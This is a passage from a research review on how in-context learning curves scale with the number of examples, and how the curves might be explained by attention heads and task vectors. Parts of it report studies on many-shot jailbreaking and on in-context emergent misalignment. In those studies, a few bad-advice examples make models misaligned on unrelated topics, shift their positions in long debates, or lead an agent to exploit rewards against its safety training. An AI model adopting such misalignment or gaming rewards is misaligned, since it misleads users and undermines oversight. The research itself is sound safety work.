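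Part of the increase may come from the error measure, NRMSE, which rises when the average probability falls, as it did under DPO, even if the typical error stays the same. A typical error of one percentage point gives an NRMSE of 0.025 if the average probability is 40%, but 0.067 if it is 15%. The published averages don't separate this effect from a real change in the shape of the curves.

All four laws got worse together, so switching between them would not have helped. Training other than DPO can also change the curve. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on about three million artificial prediction tasks, each with up to 1,024 examples in the prompt. Before this training, the model's error rate on real tables fell from 48.2% with 8 examples to 39.9% with 512. Afterwards, it fell from 41.6% to 24.7% over the same range. A power law without a floor, fitted to each pair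 of points, has an exponent of about 0.05 before the training and 0.13 after.

The tables show that training aimed at in-context learning itself can change the exponent substantially. An exponent estimated from two points is rough, but the change is too large to dismiss. The exponent therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of a model, even though Anil and colleagues found that safety training hardly changed it.

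The simplest remedy is to measure the curve again after each round of training, which takes little compute compared with the training. A formula with a term for the amount of training would be more useful, because it could forecast the curve of a model that doesn't exist yet. Wurgaft and colleagues' model does this for small networks with two known strategies. Nobody has shown that the constants change smoothly enough during safety training of large models for such a term to work, and in the small networks the fitted prior shifted abruptly.

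### Behaviours nobody measured

Every fitted curve describes a behaviour that someone decided to measure, but examples of one behaviour can also produce others. Researchers first noticed this in fine-tuning and named it emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

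Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. Their prompts contained eight examples of bad advice about either risky investments or extreme sports. They then asked 64 questions, many of them about unrelated matters such as philosophy or the model's wishes.

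About 30% of the answers were misaligned. When the researchers removed every question connected to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime, the rate was still 28.6% for the investment examples and 31.4% for the sports examples. The same bad advice presented as reference documents produced misaligned answers less than 1% of the time in the full test. This difference ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points, depending on which of ten sets of eight investment examples the prompt contained.

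Results also varied widely between models. For the investment examples, the difference was 10.9 points in xAI's Grok 4.1, while several other commercial and open models showed no difference. This makes it hard to use one model's results to decide what to watch for in another.

Plotting the rate of bad financial advice against n would reveal nothing about the model's answers on philosophy. The side effect can also appear very early. Claude 2.0 complied with no more than about 1% of harmful requests at eight shots, while in Gemini eight examples were enough to cause widespread misalignment on other subjects. The models and tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a short prompt isn't necessarily safe. Liu and colleagues always used eight examples, so their data can't show how fast the rate grows with n or which of the laws would fit it.

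Behaviour can also shift in long conversations that contain no worked examples. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In a separate test, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts about politics.

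Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers. On the political questions this variation seems small, at least for GPT-5, which changed only 1.7% of its positions after doing its own web research. It may not be small on the debate questions, which were different.

Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. In conversations of two to ten rounds where another model tried to persuade them, the models' stated positions shifted early and then stabilised, while their behaviour continued to change. A forecaster who tracked only stated positions would have concluded that the effect had levelled off. When the models read texts instead, the shift generally grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens for conservative texts but typically came early for progressive ones.

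It is unclear what n should count in such conversations. One round of debate may contain a persuasive argument and the next only repetition, so neither rounds nor tokens contain equal amounts of evidence. Anil and colleagues had already warned of drift in long conversations, and suggested that an agent rewarded by its environment might learn in context to exploit those rewards in ways that override its safety training. A developer could count the rewards in that case, but would first have to guess which exploit to look for.

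Adding a term to the fitted curve can't fix this failure, because the missing curve describes a different behaviour. Developers can reduce the risk by asking a wide range of questions at several prompt lengths and fitting a curve to each kind of answer. But even a wide range of questions can miss the problem. The fine-tuned models in *Conditional misalignment* gave acceptable answers to standard test questions but misbehaved when the questions included cues from their training. If misalignment learned from a prompt depends on similar cues, a test without them could show a misalignment rate near zero at every prompt length.

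## Can the fitted numbers be explained by what happens inside the model?

Many of these failures come without warning, because a constant such as the exponent α describes past behaviour but not its cause. Researchers could trust the constants more if they could also measure them inside the network. A clockmaker can find a pendulum's period by timing it, but can also calculate it from the pendulum's length before the first swing, and so can predict how changing the length will affect the period.

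The same standard applies to learning curves. The link between a fitted constant and a mechanism is strong if an internal measurement predicts the constant's value before anyone has seen the model's behaviour at the prompt lengths in question. It is weak if the measurement only changes in the expected direction, because almost anything in a network that relates to a task will grow or shrink as examples are added to the prompt.

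### A head that averages the shots

Anil and colleagues tried to derive a power law from a three-stage toy model of attention. Early layers condense each shot into information stored at its last token. One attention head in a middle layer then averages this information over all the shots with equal weights. The later layers produce an answer from this average and the final question, with no other access to the shots.

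Let v_i be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to shot i. After n shots, its output is

h_n = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n

The shots are random draws, so h_n scatters around the mean vector v. Independent deviations partly cancel in an average, which gives h_n a variance of K/n, where K is the variance for a single shot. Let f be the probability of the answer as a function of the head's output. If n is large, h_n is close to v, and a Taylor expansion approximates f there. For a single number instead of a vector, it is

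f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f′(v) (h_n − v) + ½ f″(v) (h_n − v)²

Over many prompts, the deviation h_n − v averages to zero and its square averages to K/n, so

average of f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f″(v) K / (2n)

The gap between the average and its limit, f(v), therefore shrinks as a power law with an exponent α of 1, a slope of −1 on log-log axes. Anil and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ in the second-order term, but this does not affect the exponent. Expanding −ln f in the same way gives the same exponent for the NLL.

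This derivation doesn't explain how a rare behaviour becomes common, because the head's average output is already v after one shot, and more shots only reduce the scatter around it. Suppose the head's output is the log odds of the answer, K is 4, and the probability of the answer approaches 10% as shots are added. From 10 shots to 100, the average NLL falls from 2.321 to 2.304, as it should in a learning curve. But the average probability also falls, from 11.4% to 10.1%. Both averages fall because unusually unfavourable prompts raise the average NLL, unusually favourable ones raise the average probability, and both kinds become less extreme as n grows.

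### Attention to the start of the text

Anil and colleagues describe a second route to the same exponent, and it does move the average. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, and some of the weight usually goes to the token that marks the start of the text. Each new shot dilutes that share. If the start token attracts as much attention as c shots, its share is

c / (n + c) = (1 + n/c)^(-1)

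For large n this is roughly c/n, so the exponent is again 1. The table shows a hypothetical case with c = 20, where the log odds of a behaviour are −5 when all the attention is on the start token and +5 when it is all on the shots.

| Shots | Share of the start token | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −5 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 80% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | 25% | 2.5 | 92% |
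| 180 | 10% | 4 | 98.2% |

The curve is S-shaped, like the ones that Bigelow and colleagues measured, although here the log odds can't rise above 5.

### Exponents that are not 1

The measured exponents don't support a universal value of 1. An exponent of 1 would divide the NLL by 128 between 1 shot and 128, or by less if the curve had a floor. The NLL for psychopathy fell by several powers of ten over about that range, while the insult curves had slopes of less than 0.1. A high floor could make an exponent of 1 look that shallow, but then half of the total fall would come between the first shot and the second. Anil and colleagues also found larger exponents in larger models on many tasks, whereas the toy model gives every network the same exponent.

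The steep curves are less of a problem for the start-token route than they seem, because the slope of −1 applies only near the end of the curve, where the expansion is accurate. In the table, the NLL falls from 0.69 to 0.08 between 20 and 60 shots, an average slope of about −2.

The start-token route also weakens Arora and colleagues' objection that the toy model can't be right because its curve levels off only as n grows. The start token's share is the bounded power law with α = 1 and n_c = c, which levels off at both ends, so the objection applies to the large-n approximation, not to the mechanism behind it. The variation in exponents is harder to explain.

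The start-token route would be easy to test in an open model. If a head gives the start token 60% of its attention at 10 shots, c must be 15, and from that we can predict where the curve will turn before testing longer prompts. A correct prediction would strongly link the fitted numbers to the head's attention. Anil and colleagues left tests of both routes to future work.

### Do real networks average their examples?

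The last stage of the toy model, in which the examples affect the answer only through one vector, has good support for short prompts. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests this by taking the activations at one token of a prompt with examples and inserting them into a run without examples. Over 18 simple tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples had given. When the prompt's examples showed one task and the inserted vector came from another, the model performed the vector's task correctly 77% to 95% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how the network forms the vector, and its results don't predict how accuracy changes with n.

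The averaging itself is less certain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, which includes a plain average as a special case. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closer to checking this directly in *From Compression to Expansion*. They gave language models many prompts for the same task and measured how much the activations at the last token varied, relative to the distance between tasks. With more examples, the representations of a task became more alike. In their analysis, attention reduces both random scatter and a systematic bias.

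The shrinking scatter matches the first route of the toy model. The shrinking bias matches the second route, since attention to the start token shifts the average output. Both matches are weak because the toy model requires a specific rate, with the variance halving whenever n doubles. Jiang and colleagues relate the effect to better performance but don't use it to predict an exponent.

Two of their other findings don't fit the toy model well. Errors in later examples disturbed the representation more than errors in earlier ones, but the toy model's attention head weights all examples equally. And the early layers of Mamba, a state-space model without attention heads, compressed task information in much the same way, so an averaging head can't be the only way to do it.

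### Signals that grow with the shots

The toy model builds on induction heads, but their importance depends on how in-context learning is measured. Yin and Steinhardt measured both accuracy after ten examples and the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. Silencing function-vector heads mainly reduced accuracy. In models with more than 345 million weights, silencing induction heads affected the loss difference more than silencing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

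The power laws for text length and for shots may therefore have different causes inside the same network. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also supports this. As context accumulated, the activation path became straighter in natural language and in grid tasks, but not consistently in few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's results rank the heads by importance, but they do not predict any constant of the curve because every accuracy test used ten examples.

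*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tracked individual attention heads as examples were added. The models had to continue patterns of arbitrary words according to one of two rules. For one rule, the contribution of the most important head in one stage of Gemma 2-2B's circuit rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. Signals in the circuit and accuracy both rose most between two and four examples.

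This is good evidence that the circuit is involved, but the study measured signal and accuracy at the same prompt lengths, so it did not use either one to predict the other. The study also added a function vector to prompts without examples, which raised accuracy on the other rule from 1% to 86%. It multiplied the vector by 25, a value chosen by trying several strengths and observing the model's behaviour.

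*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) offers a better candidate for predicting how steep a curve is. It measured how easily the task can be identified from a model's activations, and found that this correlates with performance in Llama-3.1-8B and several other models. Tasks whose representations overlapped with those of a class labelled "Null" generally had low scores, and they gained less from additional examples. An internal measurement could therefore separate steep curves from shallow ones, but the study reports only a correlation and doesn't predict the exponent.

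Anil and colleagues found that in ordinary conversations with an unfamiliar format, certain activations came to resemble those in the usual format over the first few exchanges. Since a change of format mainly affects the intercept, the similarity at the start might predict the intercept's size, though they did not test this.

Even a good internal measurement may explain only part of the curve. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that more examples moved a model's representation of a graph to where later layers could use it more effectively. But the paper reports that this is only one of several reasons for the improvement, which include shortcuts such as eliminating candidate answers. If several processes contribute, a single fitted exponent may not correspond to any one of them.

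### Looking for the prior

Steering is the best candidate for linking the fitted prior to the model's internals. When Bigelow and colleagues changed activations directly, the crossover point moved as their formula predicted, which is causal evidence. But they fitted both the strength of the effect, a, and the prior log odds, b, to the model's answers, although in their theory a follows from the geometry of the network. The experiment therefore shows what kind of change steering makes, but the size of that change still comes from fitting the curve.

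One of Bigelow and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the idea that shots and steering act on the same internal belief. They also computed steering vectors from prompts with several shots, where the belief should be stronger. When scaled to equal length, these vectors had a weaker effect than vectors computed from single questions. Bigelow and colleagues do not yet have an explanation for this.

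A more direct approach would be to read the posterior from the activations. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) considers a network that represents its context as a sum of task vectors, each weighted by the posterior probability of its task. It proves that two more transformer blocks can then approximate the Bayesian prediction. The proof does not show whether language models work this way.

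If they do, the measurement would be useful in the film-review example. The posterior of the swapped task rises from 0.9% at 10 shots to 7.5% at 20, so its odds grow ninefold. Someone who read these two values from the activations could predict the crossover at 31 shots, although the probability of the swapped label rises only from 10% to 16% between 10 and 20 shots.

There is some evidence that language models contain such information. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave existing models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and used a linear formula to recover the ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state from the activations. For most of these sources, the next-token probabilities alone are not enough to determine those beliefs. However, fitting the formula required the true beliefs, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text. The researchers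 also took their measurements after at least 15,000 tokens, when the models had finished adapting, so the results don't include a learning curve. The network also may not use the information that researchers can extract from it.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies a quantity closer to the evidence per shot. The networks saw one or two observations with the same hidden cause. One direction in their activations represented which way the evidence pointed, and the signal along it grew with the number of observations. Under Bayes' rule, two agreeing observations should give twice the log odds of one. In contexts held out from training, the networks gave the right log odds for one observation but less than double that for two, which the study attributes to the signal growing too little along this direction.

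This resembles the evidence discount, d, and is one of the few cases where a gap between behaviour and Bayes' rule corresponds to something measured inside the network. But two observations are not enough to tell whether evidence grows as n^(1-d) or in some other way.

### A network whose curve one can calculate

Only a heavily simplified network comes close to the strong standard. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied networks that learn a linear rule from examples, using a form of attention simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has D dimensions, and the loss is the squared error, scaled so that it is 1 with no examples. For a trained one-layer network and noise-free data without any special structure, the loss is

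loss(n) = 1 / (1 + n/D)

The paper prints the square of this expression, but minimising its loss formula gives the first power. The square can't be right, because n examples leave a fraction 1 − n/D of the directions unexplored when n is less than D. With n = D/10, the loss must be at least 0.9, but the square gives 0.83.

This is again the bounded power law with an exponent of 1, but now n_c equals D, which the experimenter knows in advance. With 32 dimensions, half the error remains after 32 examples and 9% after 320. On the same task, a very deep network's loss instead falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 32 examples. So the right formula depends on the network as well as the task.

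For more structured data that vary from prompt to prompt, Bordelon and colleagues derived a law with separate terms for training time t, width N, depth L and the number of examples P:

loss = c_t t^(-β_t) + c_N N^(-β_N) + c_L L^(-β_L) + c_P P^(-β_P)

Once the network is trained, the first three terms don't change with the prompt, and together they set a floor. The double law of Anil and colleagues also has one term for shots and another for model size. They found their law by fitting, whereas the exponents here follow from the data's statistics and the network's design.

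The theory therefore predicts magnitudes, and its formula for the final loss on unstructured data matches simulations of trained networks. But these networks only do regression and have no vocabulary, competing personas or safety training, so the theory can't be used to calculate an exponent for Claude or Llama.

### Fitted curves and circuit accounts compared

The approaches differ in what they require and in what they can predict.

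| | Fitted curve | Circuit account | Solvable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Behaviour at several prompt lengths | Activations, and experiments on individual components | Statistics of the training data and the design of the network |
| Access to weights | None | Full access | None for the forecast, but full access to check the mechanism |
| New conditions | Assumes that the trend continues | Can show whether the same components are active, after new measurements | Can forecast the result if its assumptions still hold |
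| Interventions | Only those with a fitted term, such as steering strength | Which components matter, and how much at the tested prompt lengths | Size of the effect of changing depth, data or prompt length |

Outsiders can often only fit curves to the behaviour of a company's closed model. Circuit accounts of large models also depend on observed behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the induction account from small networks to large ones. It identified the heads in large models by their copying behaviour, because analysing the weights was much more complicated than in small networks.

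There is a good case for keeping laws of behaviour separate from explanations of mechanism. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) observes that mechanistic and algorithmic accounts describe how a fixed architecture implements in-context learning, but not how the number of examples affects the result, and it treats its own theory of generalisation as complementary to them. Networks with and without attention can also have similar learning curves, so a law of behaviour may apply to a new architecture when a circuit found in the old one does not. Arora and colleagues fitted their curves without reference to the network's internals, and hope that the constants will help to interpret it. On this view, a forecaster can use the curves without knowing the mechanism, just as an engineer can use Boyle's law without tracking the molecules of a gas.

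Boyle's law also shows the danger of extrapolating from a fit. It fails at high pressure because molecules take up space and attract one another, effects that are hard to detect in measurements at low pressure. The regression networks of Bordelon and colleagues have a similar weakness. When every training prompt has inputs with the same statistics, the network builds those statistics into its weights. If the inputs in some direction later have r times the variance they had in training, a one-layer network's error in that direction is (1 − r)² times its initial error, however many examples it is given. A quarter of the error remains when r = 1.5, but when r = 3 the error is four times what it would be if the network always predicted zero.

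A curve fitted to the original inputs would fall smoothly towards zero and predict neither result. Someone who had examined the weights could calculate both in advance.

No one can yet do such a calculation for language models, and a partial circuit account can mislead too. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for accuracy, but in larger models the function-vector heads mattered much more. Someone who studied only the small model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. Similarly, heads that matter at 10 shots may matter less at 1,000.

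However, warning that a fitted curve may fail requires less knowledge of the model's internals than predicting the new curve. Suppose the attention heads that carry out a task contribute steadily more up to 100 shots and then suddenly less at 200. A developer would have reason to distrust the fitted curve from there on. Weak links between curves and components might be enough for a warning if the internal change comes before the change in behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to record both in prompts long enough for the curve to fail.
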